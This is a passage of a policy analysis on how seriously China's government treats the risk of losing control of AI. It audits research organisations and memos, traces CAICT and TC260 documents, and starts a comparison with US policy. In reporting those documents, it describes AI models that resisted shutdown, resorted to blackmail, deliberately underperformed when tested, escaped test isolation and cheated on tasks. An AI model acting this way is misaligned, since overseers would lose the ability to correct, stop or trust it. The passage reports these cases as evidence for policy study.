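Supporters of cooperation can reply that the share of worried experts doesn't matter much. China's leaders don't poll scientists before making a decision, and if the few they listen to are worried, the views of the rest may be irrelevant. This is a good reply to someone who cites the student survey as proof that Beijing doesn't care. A small group has already had some success. Singer and colleagues call the creation of CnAISDA a "significant victory" for people who had long warned of catastrophe, whatever the government's own motives were.

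The reply holds only if the worried few raise this particular danger with the leaders and equally senior advisers don't persuade those leaders that it is remote. Public evidence on both points is thin, since nobody outside the system knows what Zheng Nanning told the Politburo about losing control. The reply is also stronger for some kinds of agreement than for others. A few trusted advisers could persuade leaders to set up an incident channel, but technical exchange needs many competent engineers who take the problem seriously, including at companies whose staff have signed nothing. The reply is weaker for verified limits, because Zeng and Sun's honoured experts show that senior people can see an existential risk and still recommend going ahead. Leaders might therefore listen to worried advisers without being advised to slow down.

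### How to build a less biased sample

A researcher who reads Chinese could improve on the existing evidence fairly cheaply:

1. Choose the people before looking at their opinions. A suitable list would include fellows of the main computing and AI societies, members of standards committees, and technical leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Draw 100 names from it at random.
2. Search for each person's remarks in Chinese, using *shikong* and related terms, and record silence separately from disagreement. If 10 people express fear, 5 dismiss it and 85 say nothing, the fair conclusion is that most of their views are unknown.
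3. Count each person once, however many letters he or she has signed, and note what the person wants done. Huang should go down as worried and in favour of faster defences.
4. Compare the date of each remark with the official line. A warning from before January 2026, when Xi told the Politburo to prepare for technology going out of control, is better evidence of independent belief than one from the following August.
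5. Ask O’Donovan and colleagues for the answers of their 300 or so respondents in China, which would cost almost nothing.
6. In new surveys, protect people who give sensitive answers. Half the respondents could see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, while the other half see the same four plus "China should slow down its most advanced AI". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra statement, and no individual has had to admit it.

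## Checking reports by organisations that connect the two sides

Few people will look up what each of 100 randomly chosen Chinese experts has said about *shikong*. Most rely on bridging organisations, which explain Chinese AI safety work to foreigners or bring the two sides together. Several of these organisations run Track 2 dialogues, which are meetings of scholars or former officials from rival countries who don't formally represent their governments. Bridging organisations know far more about China than most of their readers do, but they all benefit if engagement with China looks worthwhile.

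| Organisation | Base | What it publishes or runs | What it gains if engagement looks worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing, with an office in Singapore | A newsletter, yearly reports on AI safety in China, tests of AI models | Clients and invitations as a go-between |
| Safe AI Forum | United States | The IDAIS meetings and their statements | Grants and guests for more meetings |
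| Carnegie's China AI Initiative | Washington | Research papers and Track 2 dialogues | Influence for both |
| Tsinghua CISS | Beijing | Essays, reports and Track 2 dialogues | Standing with officials in both capitals |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley, California | Draft treaties, memos for policymakers, a bestselling book | A plausible route to the worldwide halt it wants |

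### Money and access

American foundations pay for much of this work. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is concerned about risks from advanced AI. It funds both leading American researchers on Chinese concern about AI and the hosts of meetings where Chinese scientists express that concern. It recommended $597,717 for a project led by Matt Sheehan at Carnegie, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) records a second grant of $443,732. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* lists a grant from the same funder for the forum's operating expenses. The forum, which hosts the IDAIS meetings, began in 2023 as a project of the research group FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the meetings over two years.

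These funders fear an AI catastrophe themselves, so they would presumably want to know if China were a hopeless partner. But that finding would hurt the Safe AI Forum more than Carnegie, because the Forum would struggle to justify another meeting, while Carnegie could go on studying China as a rival.

Any bias MIRI has comes from its goal, not from a need for access to Beijing. It believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and it wants governments to agree to halt development. That plan fails if China would never join. MIRI (2025) told donors that it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and had a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists MIRI's chief executive and president among its twelve grant evaluators, along with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,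 who led a report with Zeng Yi that same year. These overlaps show how small this community is, but they aren't evidence that anyone judged their own grant.

Concordia AI depends on Chinese goodwill much more than the American groups do. In its 2024 report on AI safety in China, it says that no government or political group funds it, but discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore for work it says was unrelated to the report. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, says in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Concordia also sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps AI companies write safety frameworks.

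Concordia AI therefore sometimes reports on work it helped shape. It co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing severe risks, which AI Frontiers counts as part of a significant step forward for China. The framework is real progress, but it is weaker evidence of how far concern has spread, because an organisation that exists to promote AI safety helped write it. Tse also argues the case directly in *Time* magazine, where *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* attacks the idea that America can neglect safety because China neglects it.

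Tsinghua CISS says that its purpose is to serve "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors" and that it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, its deputy director, Xiao (2026), advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That may be sensible, but it would mostly restrain Washington. Essays from CISS are good evidence of what well-connected Chinese scholars want Americans to hear, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership fears.

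### Do they hide bad news?

A sceptic can doubt these reports without accusing anyone of lying, because an honest analyst under pressure can still give a misleading picture by choosing which documents to translate. A Carnegie researcher who dismissed Chinese officials as insincere might lose interviews, and an organisation in Beijing could lose much more. Manifund's *AI Safety Bridge in China Seed Funding*, an appeal from a would-be bridging group in Singapore, explains that the group stays out of China because the government tightly controls non-profits there. The group was competing with Concordia AI for attention, but the constraint it describes is real.

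Bridging organisations fairly often publish findings that weaken the case for China as a partner, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to impress foreigners. Concordia AI told its readers that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. In May 2026 it headlined a report on its own model tests with the finding that safeguards against misuse were improving "while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates", as its archive shows. In its 2024 report, it cited a Chinese poll in which 63% of respondents agreed that AI might lead to loss of control, but warned that the sample was unrepresentative and the term undefined.

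The American researchers also acknowledge points that weaken the case. In the *Economist* article *Technological trade-offs*, Sheehan says it is hard to know whether Chinese elites worry about the technology itself or about growing public anxiety over it. Nick Corvino is another researcher at the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, and his student survey is among the best evidence that fear of AI is not widespread in China. Even Xiao admits that Beijing has not publicly set a clear agenda for its talks with Washington.

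These organisations also read Chinese documents that most of their critics can't, so a reader who ignored them would be much less well informed. It makes sense to trust them more on some subjects than on others. Concordia AI can evidently publish bad news about Chinese models and think tanks. But it probably couldn't publish an argument that Xi is insincere about AI safety and keep its seats on standards committees, so its silence on that question is almost no evidence that he is sincere.

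### Auditing MIRI's memo

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* is a good test because it is short and cites its sources. The July 2026 version has 12 entries. The table sorts them by the speaker's rank and by whether the words MIRI chose name loss of control, describe it without naming it (for example, as AI that deceives or endangers people), or do neither.

| Entry | Rank | Loss of control |
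|---|---|---|
| Xi in Shanghai, 2026 | Top leadership | Named |
| Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Top leadership | Neither |
| Premier Li Qiang in Shanghai, 2025 | Top leadership | Neither |
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos, 2025 | Top leadership | Neither |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Foreign ministry | Neither |
| Zhang Jun at the UN, 2023 | Ambassador | Named |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Joint text of many governments | Neither |
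| CnAISDA, with Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi | Experts | Described |
| Zeng at the UN, 2023 | Expert | Described |
| Zeng's signatures and 2024 interview | Expert | Described |
| Zeng and Xue on a US Senate panel, 2026 | Experts | Described |
| Xiao Qian's article, 2025 | Expert | Neither |

Only two of the 12 entries name loss of control, and half could have come from people who had never thought about it. Only one of the two comes from the top leadership, so the memo's only evidence on whether China's leaders fear loss of control is a single clause from Xi.

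Zeng appears in four entries, the same four that describe loss of control without naming it. In one of them, the description comes from Yao, who talks about models that will deceive people. The memo names eight people, and Zeng supplies most of the vivid warnings, though a reader who skims it may see a dozen Chinese voices.

MIRI presents the statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI, and they support that modest claim quite well. But no official quoted in the memo offers to slow or stop anything. MIRI's own goal would require verified limits, while most of what it quotes shows a willingness to talk.

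All 12 entries are encouraging, partly because of what MIRI cut. It quotes Zhang Jun on humanity's need for a stop button but omits his complaint, in the same speech, about a developed country that seeks "technological hegemony". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reported both. MIRI also quotes Xi but replaces his hint about the danger of regulating too much with an ellipsis.

MIRI also missed evidence that would have helped its case. It left out Xi's January remark to the Politburo about technology going out of control. It quoted the Global AI Governance Initiative on using AI to prevent AI risks, but not its demand that AI always remain under human control. It also left out the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about unintended problems of control. Someone trying to exaggerate Chinese fear would have chosen these lines, so the memo looks more like hasty work than deliberate spin.

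MIRI published a revised version of the memo on 13 October 2026, with a thirteenth entry from the latest safety framework of the standards committee TC260. In the framework, TC260 asks whether AI's development "may exceed human anticipation and control" and treats disobedience and deception as risks of the models themselves. This is the memo's most specific evidence about loss of control. MIRI also corrected CnAISDA's founding date from June to February 2025 and removed its own statement that Xi had warned "that AI could escape human control", leaving only his words, which are vaguer. Each change makes the memo more accurate, but the new version still has no discouraging entries.

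### Auditing the sceptics

Sceptics have incentives too. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon benefit when Americans think China can't be trusted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when the defence contractor Booz Allen was already promoting the idea in a sponsored magazine article.

The China Media Project has no such obvious interest. ChinaFile's page *David Bandurski* describes it as an independent research project, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *China Media Project* reports that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, has supported some of its research. But people who study Party propaganda for a living are likely to notice censorship first.

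Alex Colville's July 2025 article for China Media Project does badly on the tests that exposed weaknesses in MIRI's memo. He quotes no Chinese leader and relies on the Cyberspace Administration's standards, a set of sample test questions and the behaviour of three chatbots, which he asked to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about the government's work for all ethnic groups, while Alibaba's model suggested some programmes and praised official ones.

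This is good evidence of censorship but almost no evidence about fear of losing control of AI, because the Party would censor chatbots whether or not its leaders feared a runaway system. Colville also found that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as a sign that the standards reflect how China mainly understands safety. It could equally mean that people who worry about international risks now have some influence on Chinese standards.

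Colville thinks both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, so people who cite the article as an argument against talks have misread it. He argues persuasively that Westerners exaggerate how much the two sides agree.

A year later Colville had moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), where he covered Xi's Shanghai speech in its newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*. He discussed open-source technology, training for developing countries and the new cooperation centres, but not Xi's call for measures against loss of control. His account differs so much from the one in MIRI's memo that a reader would hardly know they describe the same speech. But Colville also showed that Xi's slogan about openness is broad enough for Beijing to keep its most advanced models private, which removes one objection to the idea that Xi takes their dangers seriously.

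Zeng and Xue appeared on the Senate panel that Bernie Sanders convened in April 2026. MIRI lists their appearance as a promising signal, while Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) presents it as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign against American data centres. The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing, so it has a stake in discrediting the panel. It points out that both men have appeared repeatedly in Chinese state media and that Xue is a counsellor to the State Council. MIRI should have mentioned these facts, but a sincerely frightened Chinese scientist would publish in *China Daily* too. Xue's government role also makes his opinions better evidence of what Chinese leaders hear.

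Many other critical reports are about different dangers. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that Chinese models could spread the Party's information controls abroad. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) describes Western universities' work with laboratories tied to Chinese surveillance. Both are relevant to the risks of technical exchange, since Western partners could end up helping China's security services, but neither is evidence that Chinese leaders are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

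### A mixed verdict

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article, is more useful than MIRI's memo or Colville's article because it contains evidence on both sides. It praises the Shanghai AI Laboratory for testing models for dangers such as strategic deception, partly with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek signed a similar Chinese pledge in 2024 but was missing from the revised version the next year.

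The article concludes that CnAISDA "has so far taken little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world. It says this judgment would change if CnAISDA took on work inside China, such as testing advanced models, which would be stronger evidence that leaders were paying attention. Such a specific claim is easier to check than a general statement that China cares about safety.

The article still deserves some of the same caution. Singer, one of its authors, convenes Track 2 dialogues, and the article describes CnAISDA as an uncertain opportunity for foreigners. It is also largely a shorter version of the Carnegie history of CnAISDA, so the two count as one piece of research. It dates from 2025, before Xi spoke publicly about *shikong*.

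### A checklist for the next report

- **Who pays, and whose goodwill does the publisher need?** If its own website doesn't say, try the funders' lists of grants.
- **What exactly is the claim?** Evidence that Chinese officials want to talk doesn't show that they are afraid or would accept limits.
- **How many different people are speaking, and how senior are they?**
- **What do the original words say?** Look up whatever an ellipsis or paraphrase replaces, in Chinese if possible.
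- **Would the evidence be less likely if the author were wrong?** If it wouldn't, as with censored chatbots, set it aside.
- **Does the author report anything inconvenient?** If not, use the report as a list of sources and look elsewhere for a balanced judgment.
- **Where did the information come from?** Two articles based on the same interviews or the same translation are one piece of evidence.
- **Is there a newer version?** Note what the author added, corrected or quietly removed.

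## Finding where loss of control ranks among Chinese policy priorities

In July 2025 Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the Shanghai statement, which warned that some AI systems already tended to undermine their creators' control. Four months later CAICT ranked the risks of AI and put loss of control at medium-low. This doesn't mean that anyone was insincere, because officials can fear loss of control and still spend their time on other problems. The third premise, that China's leaders rank the fear high enough to change policy, therefore needs its own evidence.

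A government's priorities are easier to observe than its fears. An explicit ranking is the most direct evidence, but governments rarely publish one. Other evidence includes whether the rules on a subject are compulsory, whether its targets have dates, and how much staff and money it gets. The best evidence comes when officials have to give up one aim for another, so a government that calls safety and growth equally important but has never had to choose between them has revealed very little about its priorities.

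### CAICT's medium-low ranking

CAICT published its 58-page report on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI, the report prioritizes harms by their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Already in use | High |
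| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Advanced AI that becomes self-aware or escapes control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

Loss of control is the most severe risk in the table, but it ranks below a chatbot leaking data because CAICT thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. The maturity score lowers it again for much the same reason, that the technology doesn't exist yet, so the ranking counts one optimistic forecast about advanced AI twice.

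Such a ranking can change with a small rise in the probability of losing control of an AI system. Suppose, for illustration, that a system escaping control would do 1,000 times as much harm as a serious chatbot leak, that a leak is certain this year, and that an escape has a 1-in-2,000 chance. The expected harm of the escape (its size multiplied by its probability) is half that of the leak, so ranking it lower makes sense. If the chance rose to 1 in 200, an escape would still be very unlikely, but its expected harm would be five times that of the leak, and it would deserve more attention.

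Loss of control could make a similar jump in CAICT's categories. CAICT gives high priority to severe harms that are likely and already visible in current systems. If it came to believe that loss of control met those conditions, it would move the risk to the top group, even if its view of how severe the harm could be stayed the same. CAICT seems to disagree with the most worried scientists mainly about timing.

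A good objection to ranking risks this way is that preparation may start too late. If safeguards take five years to develop and officials get only two years' warning, a government that waits for the likelihood to rise will have them three years late. CAICT partly answers this objection by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking is limited evidence of policy because CAICT advises the industry ministry but doesn't speak for the whole Party-state. CAICT also compared AI risks only with one another, so even a high rank wouldn't have shown that officials would give up any growth to prevent loss of control.

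CAICT put its testing effort into a danger it could already measure. Alongside the ranking, it published assessments of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), rating nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in about a third of their attempts.

CAICT's next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), suggests that evidence of disobedient models had not changed the forecast. It describes one experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. But CAICT writes that global attention has moved from large-scale risks to those that hold back industry. It briefly notes that research on superintelligence has reached an early practical stage and could bring enormous risks. It discusses whether AI that surpasses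 humans would act in humanity's interests only in a closing passage on the "distant future" (远期未来).

### Three versions of a voluntary framework

The standards committee TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The three versions show how official technical advice on loss of control has changed.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control | What it asked of developers |
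|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2024 | AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people | General safety testing and data protection |
| 2.0, 2025 | People must keep the final decision at critical stages | Circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations |
| 3.0, 2026 | Some models have already refused shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken out of test environments | Safety requirements at every stage, from design to withdrawal |

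None of the three is legally binding. The lawyer Mark (2024) described version 1.0 as "non-binding yet helpful guidance" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Version 1.0 was also vague about *shikong*, which it treated as a future possibility and listed among ethical risks.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a *China Daily* article, reports that version 2.0 of TC260's framework gave loss of control its own principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that human control came first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. It also quotes Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official explainer and considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. But the framework covered nearly 30 risks, and TC260 didn't say which should come first.

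Regulators would also have had trouble enforcing the principle, because it's hard to punish a company for failing to prevent loss of control when the term has no established definition. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found none in Chinese writing about AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. It includes a box on models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue their tasks, and others that deliberately performed badly when they recognised a test. Some models escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. Western alignment researchers study the same problems, and the box is very unlikely to be about censorship or Chinese chips.

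The rise of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, explains part of the change. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that agents' actions can now affect the physical world as well as the virtual one. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing agents' risks, and its principle on preventing loss of control mentions their behaviour first. An agent that ignores instructions is a faulty product as well as a possible early sign of catastrophe, so officials and companies have a commercial reason to work on control. That helps technical exchange but does less to support limits that others can check, since a company may fix faulty agents to sell more of them.

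TC260's stated order of priorities hasn't changed. Version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), as version 1.0 did. The next clause makes preventing risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点), which also suggests a top priority, but only development is explicitly called first. TC260 also treats self-reliance as a safety issue. Its list of risks includes models that deceive their testers, but also foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

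### How voluntary is voluntary?

A Chinese company might be unwise to ignore advice written under the guidance of its regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the drafting of version 3.0. Wen accepts that the framework isn't mandatory but calls it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0 appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some were in force by October 2025. Those standards covered the labelling of AI-generated content, however, so they show that officials can act quickly but not that they consider loss of control (*shikong*) urgent.

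Remarks by officials in September 2026 suggest that they had other gaps to fill first. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, says that China lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Better guardrails would help with control, but Wang doesn't mention models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities. Another official expert, Li Yangchun, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and inspections by regulators. Such a system could help catch a dangerous model if it included the right tests.

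### The regulator's warnings

The Cyberspace Administration matters more than TC260 because it can order companies to act. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported on 10 September 2026 that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Four days later, TC260 published version 3.0 and warned in the preface that AI was beginning to improve itself.

The regulator's warning is better evidence that loss of control is a policy priority than another warning from Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi would be, since a regulator has to think about what it will do next. But TC260 wrote its framework under the regulator's guidance, so the framework's warning and the regulator's are close to a single piece of evidence.

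Sceptics can also point to the timing. Both warnings came shortly before Xi met Trump, and a government preparing for talks on AI safety has a reason to sound worried. This argument is weaker for the framework than for the earlier warning, because TC260 releases a version every September during China's cybersecurity week, a mostly domestic event, and would presumably have done so without a summit. Sheehan and Singer concluded from similar timing in 2025 that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If that is also true of version 3.0, its passages on *shikong* are probably more than diplomacy.

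### What China has made compulsory

Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules. Content control also affects testing. In its November report, CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise the risks of the most advanced models and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

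The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to evaluate Xi and the Communist Party. The model avoided the questions and suggested another topic, but it gave a detailed answer about Trump. A Chinese developer's safety team has to get these refusals right before launch, but it has no comparable legal duty to show that the model won't resist shutdown.

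China's censorship rules are evidence of what officials have cared about most so far, but they also make it easier for China to change course. Companies already have to test and register their models, so if officials became frightened of loss of control (*shikong*), they could add questions about deception and shutdown to the existing system instead of inventing a new one for controlling releases.

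The regulator can move quickly when it wants to. Around the start of 2026, it published draft rules on AI services that imitate human companions. Within months, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China) reported a ban. Prioritizing AI companions is roughly in line with CAICT's method, since emotional dependence is already affecting Chinese teenagers, while catastrophic loss of control hasn't happened.

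A comprehensive AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer, and Concordia AI concludes that the law is still under consideration but not urgent. Scholars have kept writing drafts, and in April 2026 a group at Nanjing University became the third to publish one, a short statement of principles that regulators could use as a basis for more detailed rules. Zhou Hui's proposed safety valve cannot take effect until such a law passes.

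Officials have preferred to add AI to existing laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but Concordia AI found that the clause creates no new duties for developers. Geopolitechs noted in 2025 that the regulator was in no rush to issue more binding rules and was using TC260's annual frameworks to keep its influence. The stalled AI law shows that fear of losing control hasn't been strong enough to speed it up. The delay doesn't prove that leaders are indifferent to that risk, since the law would cover many other subjects and Beijing can stop a company without it.

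### Growth has deadlines

The State Council launched the AI Plus programme in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. It aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the blog Smart AI Trends (2026). Provincial officials can fail to meet those targets, but nobody has set a date by which Chinese developers must be able to shut down a model that resists.

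AI Plus doesn't necessarily conflict with controlling AI. A factory can use a reliable model to inspect car parts without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence, and the State Council also calls for better safety in its plan. But the programme gives thousands of officials a reason to want agents deployed sooner and in more places. Some of those agents will have access to payment systems and power grids, where a loss of control would do more damage.

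According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of CnAISDA, after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 China gave more priority to AI as a source of economic growth and also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. Loss of control can therefore get more attention every year without rising among China's policy priorities, because growth is getting more attention too.

### Models that nobody can recall

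The two aims conflict most directly over open-weight models. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developer can't repair every copy. But China's leaders still support open release, and Xi did so again in his Shanghai speech.

Beijing has a strong commercial and diplomatic reason to promote open models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation opportunity to get other countries to build on Chinese technology, especially while cheap American alternatives are scarce. She expects Beijing to pursue this opportunity for as long as it can. TC260's proposed remedies have been mild by comparison. In version 2.0 of its framework, it proposed stronger assessment as the countermeasure for flaws that spread from open models, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

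The policy may be changing. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that from June 2026 the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open ones. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In October, AI Safety in China wrote that the new export controls were "not the end of open weight".

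Even the toughest of these options would be weak evidence that China fears *shikong*. A model that escapes its operators is dangerous wherever they live, so a government worried about that would also restrict its own companies' use of the model. Keeping technology from leaking abroad is a likelier motive. A rule against releasing any open model that had evaded shutdown in tests would be much stronger evidence, because China would be giving up customers and influence to prevent a loss of control.

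### What Chinese developers do

Companies have promised more than the law requires. By January 2026, 22 of them had signed the safety commitments that CAICT drafted, up from 17 in December 2024. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their practices, of which CAICT counted 43, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and preparing for emergencies. Research on the safety of the most advanced systems is only one of six subjects in the commitments, alongside others such as data protection and infrastructure security, so a company can disclose a lot without mentioning *shikong*. CAICT also suggests outside testing to verify the disclosures, which implies that such testing isn't yet routine.

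Concordia AI's own tests are less reassuring. In May, the organisation found that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported in AI Safety in China that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase can't all be due to Chinese developers becoming careless, because Concordia AI also tests foreign models and had just launched a new version of its platform. But models' ability to do harm was evidently growing faster than the safeguards.

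Z.ai is the best example of a Chinese company giving something up for safety. In August 2026 it announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist, had called for something similar in principle when he signed the Venice statement.

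The delay lasted only two weeks, though, and was meant to prevent misuse by hackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model during that time, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose lasting restrictions on who may use their best hacking models. Z.ai's safeguard could last only until it published the weights. The episode shows that a leading Chinese developer will postpone a release for safety, but not that any Chinese developer would cancel one, or would wait because it feared that the model might escape.

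Other companies were also giving safety more attention by the autumn. *AI Safety in China* reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop agents from cheating on their tasks, and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's use in cyberattacks. DeepSeek's work is the most relevant to *shikong*, since an agent that cheats to get a good score is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, though any company would do the same work to make its agents useful.

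### Did the priority rise in 2026?

There is a reasonable case that loss of control has risen among Chinese policy priorities. At the end of 2025, the clearest ranking available put it at medium-low, and it was discussed mostly by scientists and standards experts. By the following July, Schaefer saw a willingness to slow model releases. By September, Xi had raised loss of control in public, the regulator had flagged it, and TC260 was describing cases in which models had resisted their operators. A wish to impress Americans can't fully explain the change, because much of it appeared in Chinese documents for domestic officials and companies.

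Loss of control (*shikong*) ranked low in CAICT's assessment because it scored low on likelihood and on the maturity of the technology behind it. Both scores should rise now that models have deceived testers and broken out of isolation. If CAICT ranked the risks again today by the same method, loss of control would probably place above chatbots that leak data.

This evidence is consistent with loss of control being a low priority for China, since a low priority can still be above zero and can change. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The rhetoric has changed considerably since then. In practice, China still has no binding rule or deadline aimed at catastrophic loss of control, and CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget as of the last close examination. Where safety has conflicted with open release,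 the result has been a two-week delay by one company because of concerns about hacking.

Loss of control most likely rose among China's policy priorities in 2026, from a low starting point, and still ranks below growth, self-reliance and political control. That is high enough for Beijing to want warnings about AI accidents and better ways to test agents, since neither requires it to give up much, but not high enough to make China a likely partner in capping AI development. The ranking could change quickly because it seems to depend on a forecast that catastrophe is far away, which one serious escape by a Chinese model might overturn.

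## Applying the same tests to the US government

The US and Chinese governments both put AI development first. China's standards committee TC260 calls it the "first priority", and accelerating innovation is the first of three pillars in the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025. A sceptic who cites TC260's wording as a sign that Chinese officials don't really fear losing control of AI would have to conclude the same about US officials.

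Some American officials evidently do take the dangers seriously, so that conclusion would be too quick. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in September 2026 that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A government can want such warnings and still put growth first. Suppose 95% of unworried governments and 85% of worried ones would call development their priority. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so we can learn from the phrase how governments talk about AI, but almost nothing about what Chinese leaders believe.

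The comparison is also the way to check the fourth premise, that Washington is in a similar position to Beijing.

### Trump's words

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Xi then stood beside him at the White House and called for AI to stay under human control.

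The two leaders spoke again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Trump describes AI as "almost completely good", admits it has "some bad elements" that need careful management, and says he won't allow anything that would "control and stifle" it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's repeated call for human control. The two leaders did differ, but Xi also called AI an engine of growth and urged countries to use more of it.

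Trump doesn't mention or describe loss of control in any of these remarks. If Xi had spoken this way, sceptics would quote him constantly. Yet Bessent made his proposal in the same week as Trump's UN speech, and Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. A leader's public remarks can therefore be a poor guide to what his government will agree to, and this applies to Xi's encouraging remarks as well as Trump's discouraging ones.

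American officials also object to some kinds of agreement more than others. In New Delhi in February 2026, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. He was rejecting rules made by many countries together, which doesn't rule out a deal between two countries.

### The June 2026 order

Trump's main order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from 2 June. It sets up a process with three steps:

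1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
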